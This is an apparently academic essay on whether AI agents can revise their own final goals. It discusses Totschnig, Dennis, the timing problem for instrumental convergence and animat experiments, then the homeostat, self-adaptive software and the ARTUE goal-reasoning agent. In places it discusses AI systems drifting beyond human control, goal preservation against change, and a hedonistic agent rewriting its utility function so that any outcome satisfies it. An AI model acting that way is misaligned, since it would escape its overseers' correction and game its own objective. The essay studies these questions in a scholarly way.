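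Totschnig argues that more precise wording doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms also depend on theories. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels through a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so the definition relies on their understanding of light and time. Suppose someone today received an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. She could read the instruction as its author did and conclude that nobody can carry it out, or she could try to work out what the author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry. Judges who interpret old constitutions face a similar choice.

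Whether reinterpretation counts as goal revision depends on what belongs to the system's goal and what belongs to its model of the world. Suppose the warehouse robot has a penalty of 6 minutes per near-miss and counts any pass within a metre of a person as a near-miss. It then learns that half of the people it passes in the packing area stand behind a safety screen, and stops counting them. The short route's score falls from 6 minutes to 3 + 6 × 0.25 = 4.5 minutes, so the robot leaves the wall and drives through the packing area. The penalty and the wording of the objective have not changed. If the designers wanted to keep people safe, the robot has corrected a factual mistake. If they wanted it to stay a metre away from everyone, perhaps because it frightens the workers, it now has a different goal.

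Defenders can say that the goal stays the same in name. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a powerful learner will come to understand the words that state its goal, so for practical purposes the agent decides what its goal is. Prediction is difficult, but that doesn't establish autonomy in Kant's sense. A student who misreads an assignment hasn't chosen her own assignment, even if she hands in something her teacher never expected.

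Totschnig makes a stronger claim about whether an agent considers its goal valid, which runs as follows:

1. An AI with human-level general intelligence would understand the world in general, including its own construction and history.
2. It would therefore also understand what goals are.
3. A goal has authority over an agent only because it serves some value or principle.
4. So the AI would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by values that the AI itself recognised.

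He calls this argument "incontrovertible". In an earlier paper, he argued that we should expect a general AI to change its original goal, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

Defenders of the finality argument can reject step 3. By their definition, an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, so the goal needs no support from anything higher. An AI could understand that nobody can justify covering the planet with paper clips and still carry on making them. Step 4 is also doubtful, because understanding a standard is different from acting on it. An anthropologist can master the rules of a religion without following any of them. Language models can now discuss at length whether a goal is justified, which makes steps 1 and 2 easier to believe than they were in 2020, but this ability doesn't show whether such judgements control what a system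 pursues.

If Totschnig is right, the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under human control. He accuses his opponents of imagining future AI on the model of today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), writing on a research-ethics blog, suggests that both sides project an image onto future AI and argue only about which image is right. He asks whether deciding that is a meaningful aim.

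### How actual systems compute goals

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that people may well build AIs that change their utility functions, but her main reason is that real systems have imperfect models of the world and don't always maximise anything.

In automated planning, a goal is usually a description of a state of the world, which the program either brings about or doesn't. Such a program would try to make enough paper clips rather than as many as possible, and it need not have a final goal. Researchers have developed ways for these programs to select among goals, but according to Dennis, there is no widely agreed way for them to add new ones.

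Programs that use utilities often don't strictly maximise them. A program that is short of time may take the first action that looks good enough. A cautious program may prefer a guaranteed 50 points to an even chance of 0 or 120, although the gamble averages 60. A program with logical rules may rank every permitted action above every forbidden one, whatever their scores. Any of these programs can choose an action that lowers its expected utility, so the finality argument doesn't rule out a choice to change its utility function.

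Even a strict maximiser can change its utility function by accident. It chooses actions using a model, and Dennis points out that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. So an action that looks harmless in the model may alter the function. This refutes the claim that such an agent's goal can never change, but it has little bearing on whether a change can be rational. An agent that overwrites its goal by mistake has been damaged, judged by the goal it lost. The deliberate cases are closer to what Totschnig has in mind, although a rule that permits a bad choice doesn't explain why an agent would make that choice.

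Dennis then asks what Totschnig's "values" could be inside a computer. They could be a hierarchy of utility functions, in which a lower function scores paper clips and a higher one scores service to humanity. When the world has enough paper clips according to the higher function, the system replaces the lower function with one for a more useful product. Dennis expects Totschnig to object that the higher function is now the fixed final goal. She isn't sure that this matters, because many people would call a machine fully autonomous if it adopted and dropped goals for the good of humanity.

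Engineers have also written values as rules. Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A later design by Bremner and colleagues can also direct a system to evaluate actions it hadn't considered. In a third approach, a system learns one reward function for its task and another for ethical constraints. These values limit how a system pursues its goal and don't give it a new one, though Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also give a system new goals.

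How much control people keep over an AI would depend on where its values come from. Dennis thinks that if designers can install the values, and specify them accurately, they could have an AI that is both fully autonomous and friendly. If the AI finds its own values, designers lose the guarantee that it will be friendly. Dennis and Totschnig agree that goals can change, but disagree about whether an agent whose highest standard is fixed can count as autonomous.

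### The timing problem

Totschnig tries to show that an intelligent agent would have a reason to change its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, make the more limited argument that an agent can drop its goal without violating instrumental rationality. They dispute the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them.

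They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality, since their claims are supposed to hold for almost any final goal that a superintelligence might have. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. It doesn't require the agent to have any particular goal.
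2. An agent therefore violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal that it has at that time.
3. Before the agent drops a goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve that goal.
4. After the agent drops the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take any means to it.
5. So there is no time at which dropping the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She did the painting her goal required on the first day, and she stopped only after she had lost the goal.

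A common account of means-rationality supports the first two steps. A review of Michael Bratman's essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the bare requirement of means-end consistency. A person violates it if she is committed to an objective, a particular means is clearly necessary, and she refuses both to adopt the means and to give up the objective. In symbols, a consistent agent must satisfy

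$$\neg\,(G\wedge N\wedge\neg M)$$

where $G$ means that the agent has the goal, $N$ that it believes the means to be necessary, and $M$ that it intends to take the means. Someone who wants to run a marathon and knows that she must train can satisfy the requirement by training, which makes $M$ true, or by giving up the marathon, which makes $G$ false. Giving up may still be a bad decision. As *Instrumental Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, what a person can coherently intend may differ from what she has reason to do.

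In the timing argument, Southan and colleagues deny only that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They don't predict that any AI will abandon its goals. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and an agent may rationally keep its goal for that reason. The argument also doesn't apply to accidental changes, or to a system whose code prevents it from changing its goal. An agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. For example, someone who believes that murder is wrong has a moral reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. But the claim that means-rationality requires agents to keep their goals is supposed to cover every rational agent, including one with no moral beliefs and no well-being to protect.

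Southan and colleagues' agent can drop its goal even if it gains nothing by doing so, whereas Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because the new one gives it a higher score.

### Objections and replies

Southan and colleagues discuss what they call the delay objection. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't finish it unless she keeps that goal. She is refusing a necessary means to a goal she still has, which step 2 counts as a violation. The irrationality lies in refusing the means, so it doesn't matter that the failure to paint the wall comes only the next day.

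They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of something it will need later. Marian would violate means-rationality if she threw away her paint on the first evening. They make an exception when the thing she will lack is the goal itself. By the time the wall fails to get painted, painting it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

The reason Southan and colleagues give seems to apply to too many cases. Suppose a parent wants her children to have enough money after her death, when she will no longer have any goals. If failing to meet a goal matters only while one still has it, she could never be means-irrational in refusing life insurance, however much she wants her children to have the money. Most people would say she was acting against her own goal. To avoid this result, Southan and colleagues need another reason to treat losing a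 goal differently from losing money or paint.

The consistency requirement helps to explain why people disagree about the case. Under it, Marian may give up her goal, but she may not keep it while refusing the means. She satisfies the requirement if she stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she decides to ignore the button, but violates it for the rest of the day if she ignores the button and goes on wanting a blue wall until midnight. So the timing problem is most convincing when an agent drops its goal at once, and least convincing when an agent knowingly lets itself lose the goal later.

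A theory of rationality over longer periods could also challenge step 2. *Précis of Rational Powers in Action* argues that instrumental rationality governs long-term ends, such as writing a book, which nobody can achieve through a single choice. A writer who keeps putting off her book may make no mistake on any particular day and still fail to pursue her end rationally over the year. If so, checking an agent moment by moment can miss a failure of means-rationality. But the objection applies better to procrastinators, who keep their end throughout, than to a writer who gives up the book.

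Another objection concerns agents whose present goal covers the whole future. Suppose an AI makes 10 paper clips a day and has 100 days left. Today it can choose between two actions that each produce 10 clips, but one also replaces its goal with baking cakes.

| What the AI's present goal counts | Clips if it keeps the goal | Clips if it switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| clips made today | 10 | 10 |
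| clips made over all 100 days | 1,000 | 10 |

If the AI's goal covers only today, the AI has no reason to prefer either action. If the goal covers all 100 days, switching loses 990 clips, judged by the goal the AI has when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the second way.

Southan and colleagues reply that the AI can use its present goal to evaluate the future while foreseeing that it won't have that goal later. The missing 990 clips would be a failure by that goal, but by then the goal would no longer be the AI's own.

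This reply works for an agent that wants to succeed at whatever goals it has at the time, but not for one that simply wants there to be more paper clips. That agent ranks futures without regard to anyone's goals, so it prefers a future with 1,000 clips to one with 10, even if nobody in the future with 10 wants any more. Southan and colleagues can answer that they are discussing rational agents in general, not this particular utility function. If so, their argument is compatible with the theorem about realistic agents. The theorem describes what an agent does if it maximises a function over its whole future, and they deny that every rational agent has to maximise such a function.

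Some critics respond that an agent willing to drop a goal in this way never really had it. If an employee tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but he has no desire to finish it, the boss may reasonably doubt that it is a goal. On this view, having a goal includes a tendency to protect it. Southan and colleagues define a final goal more broadly, as any end that an agent pursues for its own sake. They point out that a superintelligence may not care about its goals the way people do. The broader definition suits the claim they criticize, since goal preservation is supposed to hold even for very alien minds. But the definition also makes their conclusion less relevant to any machine that does protect its goals.

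The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to reach a more traditional conclusion. He considers Sia, a superintelligent agent whose intrinsic desires are unknown, and finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve those desires. Decision theory compares the expected value of the options at the moment of choice, so an irrational choice already counts as a failure when the agent makes it.

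*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Gallow, as well as Southan and colleagues, among the critics of the broader argument from convergent means. It adds that a means to one of an agent's goals doesn't necessarily serve all its final goals taken together. The same applies to keeping a goal, since an agent that wants both paper clips and cakes might have to drop one goal to make progress on the other.

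### Two animats with the same fitness

Observers can easily attribute a goal to a system that doesn't have it. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed only to find things that appear blue and shoot them with a laser. Someone watching might say that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but its program has no measure of how much blue is left. The robot can't revise the goal of minimising blue because it never had that goal.

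Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, looks for a property inside a system that could make a goal its own. She uses animats, simulated creatures controlled by tiny evolved networks. Each animat lives in a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high, where blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. It senses blocks directly above it and can move one square sideways per step. It must catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness is the number of blocks it handles correctly.

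An animat's network has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The networks started with no connections and evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection. Thirteen of the 50 separate populations produced animats that made no mistakes.

Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. One has a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also send signals to each other. The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits the behaviour of both animats perfectly. But the experimenters used that same rule to select the animats, so the description may reflect the experiment more than the animats themselves.

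One way to look for the goal inside an animat is to measure how much its network represents about the blocks. Albantakis describes the measure

$$R=H(E:M\,|\,S)$$

which is the information that the internal states $M$ share with features of the environment $E$, beyond what the sensors $S$ already supply at that moment. A simple camera scores zero, however detailed its pictures, because it only copies its input. In a similar task, even larger animats with 10 hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, which is less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

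A higher score wouldn't settle the matter either. The researcher chooses which features of the environment to include in $E$, much as an analyst chooses the viability function in the theory of semantic information. The measure can therefore include information that is useful to the researcher but has no effect on what the animat does.

Albantakis looks instead at how the elements constrain one another. An element in state $m_t$ has cause information

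$$ci=D\big(p(z_{t-1}|m_t),\,p(z_{t-1})\big)$$

where $z_{t-1}$ is the previous state of the system and $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. Consider an AND gate, which switches on only if both its inputs were on. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely beforehand, a gate that is on leaves only one possible combination. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$, that is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. A gate that is off leaves three combinations, or $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.42$ bits. Effect information is defined in the same way for the system's next state.

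Albantakis uses integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness she helped develop, to find out whether the elements form a whole. Its central quantity, Φ, is roughly the least information a system would lose if it were divided into parts. In a feedforward network, at least one part receives no influence from the rest, so Φ is zero. In the other animat, the two hidden elements constrain each other, so Φ is above zero for that pair. The sensors and motors don't belong to this whole, because the sensors receive nothing from inside the network and the motors send nothing back.

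Albantakis concludes that the linked pair forms a causally autonomous entity with its own boundary, while the feedforward network is a cascade of switches whose boundary an observer could draw anywhere. Only the integrated animat contains something that could have a goal, but she doesn't claim that it has one. She treats integration as necessary for a system to have its own goals, but far from sufficient. The animat's two-element core has at most three mechanisms, which at best allow distinctions like "same" and "different", and she thinks intrinsic goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms.

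The animats also provide some evidence about when integration evolves. In the simple task, 6 of the 13 strains that performed perfectly had feedback connections, so feedback gave no clear advantage. In a harder task, where the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they needed more memory and evolved more integrated networks. Albantakis says that a feedforward network could in principle solve any task with enough elements and time, but that an integrated network needs fewer elements.

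The experiment shows that two systems can have the same fitness but different internal organisation. The claim that integration makes a goal a system's own comes from the theory Albantakis used to interpret the networks, not from the experiment, so a critic can reject the theory and still accept every result about the animats.

### Systems that produce themselves

Some theorists trace goals to the way organisms build themselves. A bacterium continually rebuilds its membrane and the enzymes that do the rebuilding. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Enactive theorists, who developed their ideas further, argue that it creates a standard of good and bad for the organism. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism whose metabolism needs it. If a bacterium needs sugar, swimming towards it helps the bacterium continue to exist,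 whether or not anyone is watching.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactive theorist, argued that an organism needs more than self-production for things to be better or worse for it. It must also detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them. If it merely continued until it broke down, it would be either alive or dead, with no better or worse conditions in between.

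The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman apply similar ideas to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Jaeger has argued separately that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an outside agent supplies an algorithm's environment and target. The joint paper focuses on affordances, the opportunities that things offer to a particular agent. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or hold a door shut, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that an algorithm therefore can't handle such uses in general, and that only organisms can exploit truly new ones. They think choosing goals depends on this ability.

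A bacterium that stops finding food falls apart as a direct result, whereas a warehouse robot that stops delivering parcels keeps running until the firm scraps it, and the firm could just as easily scrap it for some other reason. Only the firm's decisions connect the robot's standard of success to the processes that keep it running.

But self-production explains some human goals poorly. A hunger striker pursues a political goal even though it harms her body. Enactive theorists can reply that people also maintain habits and social identities, which can conflict with the body's needs. If a self-maintaining pattern of habits can give a person her own goals, however, it is harder to explain why a self-maintaining pattern in software could not do the same for an artificial system.

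### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a goal by its role, as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, leads an agent to plan, and makes the agent try other means when the usual ones fail. On this view, a computer with such a state has a goal, whatever it is made of and whoever built it. Functionalists can add that nobody chooses all of their goals from scratch, and that a child whose parents taught her to value honesty can still have honesty as a goal of her own.

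Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention in *AI Survival Stories* that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals quite literally. They cite Cappelen and Dever's argument that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, have beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a view doesn't imply that everything has the goals observers attribute to it. The blue-shooting robot, for example, fails the functionalist test because nothing in its program would lead it to look for another way to remove blue things if its laser broke.

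A functionalist who considers only the relation between inputs and outputs would treat the two animats alike, because both respond correctly to every block. A functionalist who also considers the roles of internal states could distinguish them, but wouldn't accept that Φ alone decides the matter.

### Evidence that could separate the views

The claim about affordances is the easiest to test because it is about what algorithms can't do. Researchers could give a robot a practical problem and a set of objects that nobody had described or used before, and see whether it finds uses for them. The objects must be new because a system trained on human writing might otherwise repeat a use that a person had already found. Regular success would count against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's claim. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the cause might be a lack of skill rather than a lack of self-production.

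A better test of self-production would compare two robots with the same control software and ability to learn. One would have to gather its own energy and make its own replacement parts, while laboratory staff maintained the other. If only the self-maintaining robot came to pursue new goals that its designers had not specified or rewarded, that would suggest self-production matters. If both robots did, or neither did, the result would support the functionalist view. The researchers would need to keep the robots' experiences as similar as possible, because having to find energy could by itself teach a robot more about its surroundings.

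To test the functionalist account of a particular system, researchers could change the internal state they believe is its goal. If that state is a goal, the system should change its plans in many situations and find new ways to reach the new goal. If only one habitual action changes, they have probably found a rule for that action. This test would show whether the state works as a goal, but an enactive theorist could still deny that the goal is the system's own.

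Behaviour alone can't test Albantakis's criterion. If a feedforward network with enough parts can match any integrated one, no record of what a system does can reveal whether its Φ is zero. Researchers can calculate Φ from the wiring of a small network, but in using it to test the criterion they already assume that integration is what matters. Similarly, if a theorist defines a system's "own" goals as the goals of a self-producing organism, no experiment on a computer could count against the claim that computers lack them. The disagreement would then be about how to use the word "own", and researchers could study whether and why a machine changes its goals without settling that disagreement.

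## Machines built to change their settings or goals

Since the 1940s, engineers have built machines that reconfigure themselves, and some later programs can switch goals partway through a task. Their builders know which parts can change, so they don't have to infer a change of goal from behaviour alone.

### The homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 to show how a brain could adapt by a purely mechanical process. An animal stays alive only while certain quantities, such as its body temperature, remain within limits. Ashby called these quantities essential variables.

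The homeostat had four electrical units, each with a needle that could swing to either side of a central position. Each needle's position determined the current its unit sent to the others, and those currents moved the other needles. The needle positions served as essential variables. If a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit stepped to another of its 25 positions, which changed how strongly and in which direction the incoming currents moved that needle. Ashby chose the values for these positions at random. The switch kept stepping every few seconds until the needle came back within its limits. Together, the four switches allowed $25^4=390{,}625$ arrangements.

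A simplified version with two units shows how the machine handles a disturbance. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the distances of the two needles from the centre:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1+a\,x_2,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-x_2+b\,x_1$$

The first term in each equation pulls the needle back to the centre. The number $a$ is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and $b$ is the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. A push that travels round the loop comes back multiplied by $ab$. The needles settle if $ab$ is below 1 and keep moving away from the centre if it is above 1.

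Suppose $a=2$ and $b=-1$, so $ab=-2$. If someone knocks a needle slightly, both needles swing and then settle, and no switch moves. The experimenter then reverses the connection from unit 1 to unit 2, which makes $b=1$ and $ab=2$. The needles move away from the centre until the first one crosses its limit and its switch steps to a new value, say $a=3$. This makes the instability worse, because $ab$ is now 3. The switch steps again, to $a=-0.5$. This makes $ab=-0.5$, so the needles return to the centre and the switch stops.

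The disturbance led the machine to change $a$ from 2 to −0.5, but the limits stayed where Ashby had set them. So the machine changed how it met a fixed criterion.

If the experimenter restores the original connection, $b$ is −1 again and $ab$ is 0.5. The needles still settle, so the machine keeps its new wiring. This complicates the earlier suggestion that restoring the old environment can reveal a changed goal. A robot that has raised its near-miss penalty keeps its new route when the old conditions return, but a machine that has only changed how it meets the same standard may also keep its new behavior. In the homeostat, the experimenter can tell the difference by pushing a needle and seeing how far it has to go before the switch moves.

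The fixed limits also make the machine useful. If each step of the switch gave the limits new random values too, they would sooner or later end up wider than the needle can swing. After that, no disturbance would trigger another search, even with the needle stuck at one end. The machine would then be like the hedonistic agent that installs a utility function any outcome satisfies.

The homeostat's random search also gets slow as the number of variables grows. If 100 essential variables each have an even chance of being within limits after a random rewiring, and all must be within limits at once, the machine needs about $2^{100}$ attempts on average. At one attempt per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the machine can settle the variables one at a time, without upsetting those already settled, it needs about 200 attempts. Ashby recognised the problem and argued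 that a machine can adapt piece by piece when the parts of its environment are only loosely connected.

### Software that reconfigures itself

Self-adaptive software calculates its adjustments instead of searching for them at random. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) divides such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users want. The managing system monitors and adjusts the managed system, using adaptation goals that people supply.

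One example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio to a central gateway. The adaptation goals are to keep packet loss below a threshold and make the batteries last as long as possible. Each sensor can transmit at minimum, medium or maximum power. More power gets more packets through interference but drains the battery faster.

The managing system typically runs a loop with four stages, which engineers call monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. Suppose the network is at minimum power when users begin to need 20 packets a second instead of 5. The managing system measures the new demand and the current interference (monitoring). It works out that minimum power is no longer enough but that medium or maximum would be (analysing). It picks medium, because that saves more battery (planning), and sends the new setting to the sensors (executing). The same loop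 then runs again as conditions change:

| Packets needed per second | Interference (more negative is worse) | Power setting | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 dB | minimum | 5 to 8 years |
| 20 | −5 dB | medium | 3 to 5 years |
| 15 | −20 dB | maximum | 1 to 3 years |
| 5 | −20 dB | medium | 3 to 5 years |
| 5 | −10 dB | minimum | 5 to 8 years |

The settings change four times in this table, while the adaptation goals stay the same. The loop is more predictable than Ashby's switch because the software estimates the result of each setting before trying it, but those estimates are only as accurate as its model of the network.

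Even a system with several goals doesn't necessarily choose them. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, define adaptation by a list of pairs $(E,\gamma)$, in which $E$ is an environment and $\gamma$ is a goal. A system $S$ can adapt to the whole list if it meets the paired goal in every environment on it:

$$S\otimes E\models\gamma\quad\text{for every }(E,\gamma)$$

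Here $S\otimes E$ is the system operating in that environment, and $\models$ means it satisfies the goal. One system is at least as adaptive as another if it can handle every list the other can. A system could be very adaptive by this definition even if someone else wrote all of its goals.

### Beyond the design domain

The sensor network can't deliver 40 packets a second at any power setting. Weyns and Andersson describe limits like this by a system's operational design domain, a term that engineers of self-driving cars use for the roads, speeds and weather a car is built to handle. They define it for any computing system as

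$$ODD_S=\{(u,c)\mid (u,c)\text{ satisfies }(R,B,C)_S\}$$

where $c$ is an operating context and $u$ is the utility the system provides in it. $R$ stands for the requirements the engineers designed for, $B$ for the constraints and $C$ for the range of contexts. In the sensor network, $u$ is the number of packets per second and $c$ is the interference. The network can carry up to 30 packets a second when interference is between 0 and −10 dB, and its capacity falls to 10 at −30 dB. Every program has a domain of this kind, whether or not anyone has written it down, although for a trained neural network its edges may be hard to find.

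Self-adaptation moves a system within its domain. If users want something outside that domain, engineers have to extend the system, and Weyns and Andersson expect that they won't be able to keep doing this by hand as systems grow more complex. They propose a system that extends its own domain. Suppose the network's owners now want 20 to 40 packets a second with interference as bad as −20 dB. This new region is the evolution target, and the new domain should be the old domain plus the target.

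An "evolutionary engine" would then search a "computing warehouse", a catalogue of software parts with machine-readable data sheets. In the paper's example, the engine finds a radio module that can switch between two frequencies and carry up to 50 packets a second with interference down to −30 dB. It adds the module to a model of the network, tests the combination in a sandbox, and installs the module once the tests give enough evidence that the network will meet the target.

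In this example, the system works out how to meet a new goal that its owners supply. In a second case, the system comes closer to setting its own target. Suppose new machinery in the building unexpectedly raises the interference to −35 dB. The system detects the anomaly, looks for a part that works at −35 dB, and takes its evolution target from the part's data sheet.

But the old requirements still matter. If the only suitable part delivers 2 packets a second at −35 dB, its data sheet doesn't show whether that is enough, and it wouldn't be for someone who needs 5. The system can now operate in a wider range of conditions, but its owners still decide whether the extension is worth keeping, based on what they consider good performance.

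No one had built the design when Weyns and Andersson published it, and they call it exploratory and partly speculative. Their list of what engineers still have to create includes the warehouse and a way for software to match the meaning of a data sheet to its own needs. Language-model systems that rewrite their own code have since automated some of the engine's work, but they generally keep a rewrite because it does well on a benchmark, which is a narrower test than whether a running system can safely extend its design domain.

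### Agents that form new goals

Research on goal reasoning deals with programs that decide which goal to pursue. One version, goal-driven autonomy, comes from Molineaux, Klenk and Aha's *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010). Their agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), operates in simulations where much of the situation is hidden and which may include opponents.

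An imaginary supply ship can show how such an agent works. The agent's goal is to deliver cargo to a port. A planner breaks the delivery down into smaller tasks until it reaches actions the ship can carry out, and predicts what the ship should observe after each one. Off a headland, the agent expects empty water, but the ship's sensors pick up a fishing boat sitting low in the water. The agent compares this observation with its prediction and registers a discrepancy.

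Next the agent looks for a hidden fact or event that would explain what it has observed. Suppose it concludes that the boat has hit a mine. If people are aboard a sinking vessel, one of the agent's rules creates the goal of rescuing them, with priority 9. If there are mines in a shipping lane, another rule creates the goal of warning other ships, with priority 6. Delivering the cargo has priority 5. The agent ranks the three goals, plans the rescue, and leaves the warning and the delivery for later.

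The agent's choice of goal depends as much on how it explains an observation as on the observation itself. If it had concluded that the boat was just carrying a heavy catch, neither rule would have applied and the ship would have sailed on. A mistaken explanation can therefore lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal even when every rule works as intended.

The rescue delays the delivery and doesn't help to complete it, unlike a delivery robot's detour to recharge, which is only a subgoal. The agent's current goal determines which actions it chooses here, so replacing delivery with rescue is goal revision.

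ARTUE forms new goals using rules that its designers wrote by hand and call principles. They also supplied the model of the world that it uses to make predictions and explanations. An agent with the supply ship's rules might detect a cloud of volcanic ash and explain it correctly, but it would not form a new goal without a rule about ash. These rules and priorities are its governing criterion, and nothing that happens on a voyage changes them.

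Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the University of Southern California developed for training naval officers. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009) had already adapted the simulator for research on software agents in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*. Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed. The second finding is useful evidence about the architecture, because before the test it was possible that an agent that could detect surprises but not explain them would do just as well.

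*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (2013) continues this work by testing the hypothesis that an agent responds more effectively to unexpected events if it can reason about its goals. In the Navy simulator and an open-source strategy game, goal reasoning outperformed both planning once at the start and replanning whenever necessary for the original goal. The comparison with replanning is more informative because it separates the effect of changing the goal from that of finding new ways to reach the old one.

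Still, how much this result shows depends on what the experimenters' score rewards. If a scenario gives points for rescuing people, an agent whose only goal is to deliver cargo will lose those points however well it plans. It might do just as well as the goal reasoner if its objective included rescues from the start. For example, a planner that maximised one fixed utility function valuing a rescue above a delivery would also turn the ship around.

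The goal-reasoning version may be easier to run and maintain. It plans for the delivery without considering every possible emergency, and a programmer can add a rule about ash without rewriting the rules about mines. These are good engineering reasons to let an agent change goals, but its range of possible goals is no wider than the fixed utility function could make it.

In preliminary tests at sea, a team that included the Naval Research Laboratory used goal-driven autonomy to control an underwater vehicle that detected a possibly hostile ship during a survey. In experiments on goal ordering for teams of underwater vehicles, described in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop*, four methods showed no combined advantage in reward and risk over two simpler baselines, although one method had lower risk than either baseline. In *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (2022),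 Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox still called goal management for autonomous agents an unsolved problem.

### Adaptive selection of goals

The cosmologist George Ellis's *Top-down causation and emergence* (2011) offers terms that help to compare these machines. It distinguishes several ways in which conditions at a higher level of organisation can affect what happens at a lower one. In feedback control, a system such as a thermostat measures the gap between its actual state and a fixed goal, and acts to reduce it. In adaptive selection, many variants exist and those that suit the environment survive, as in evolution. Adaptive information control combines the two, so the system pursues goals through feedback, but a fitness criterion selects the goals. Ellis's example is an animal that learns to treat a sound as a warning, where the fitness criterion is avoiding unpleasant stimuli.

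| Machine | What it changes | What decides whether the change lasts | Who set that standard | Nearest of Ellis's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | wiring | limits on the needles | Ashby | adaptive selection of wiring |
| Sensor network | power setting | packet loss and battery life | owners and engineers | feedback control |
| Self-evolving network (a design) | components | the evolution target | owners, or a data sheet judged by their requirements | feedback control, with goals that people update |
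| ARTUE | current goal | rules and priorities | designers | adaptive selection of goals |

ARTUE fits the last category only loosely, because Ellis describes goals that change with experience, as when an animal learns from repeated shocks. The supply ship responds to its situation, but it would still give a rescue priority 9 even after a hundred rescues had proved pointless.

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield put the idea into mathematical form. In a simplified notation, Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives an individual at time $n$ the goal

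$$g_n=G_n(s_1,\ldots,s_n;\;e_1,\ldots,e_n)$$

where $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ are the states the individual has been in so far and $e_1,\ldots,e_n$ are the states of its environment. The individual then moves at random until it happens to reach its goal, and stays there. Butterfield admits that such a random process hardly deserves to be called control or learning, though he says that more realistic versions would fit the same framework. It resembles the homeostat's search, except that the homeostat starts searching again after the next disturbance.

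The equation allows the goal $g_n$ to differ at every step and to depend on everything that has happened so far. But the functions $G_n$ that turn histories into goals are part of the model from the start, so an agent's goals can depend on a lifetime of experience without the agent ever revising the rule that produces them. If ARTUE learned from its pointless rescues, it would be more flexible, but it still wouldn't be revising that rule.

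Ellis later treated changes to that rule as a separate kind. According to *Ellis--Chapter Four*, Isaac's (2016) blog summary of a chapter by Ellis, Ellis's longer list distinguishes the adaptive selection of outcomes, goals and selection criteria. The supply ship would be doing the third if it adjusted its priorities after each voyage according to, say, how many lives it had saved. The number of lives saved would then be a fixed standard that somebody had chosen, and the sequence ends with a person's choice for the machines in the table too. For living things, Ellis ends it with survival, which he describes as the same "meta-goal" for every organism.

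### What a working machine can prove

One working example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, even if the machine isn't very capable. The homeostat showed that a machine can recover from an unfamiliar disturbance without its builder working out the right response in advance, since Ashby didn't know which wiring it would settle on. ARTUE showed that a program need not always serve the goal it started with.

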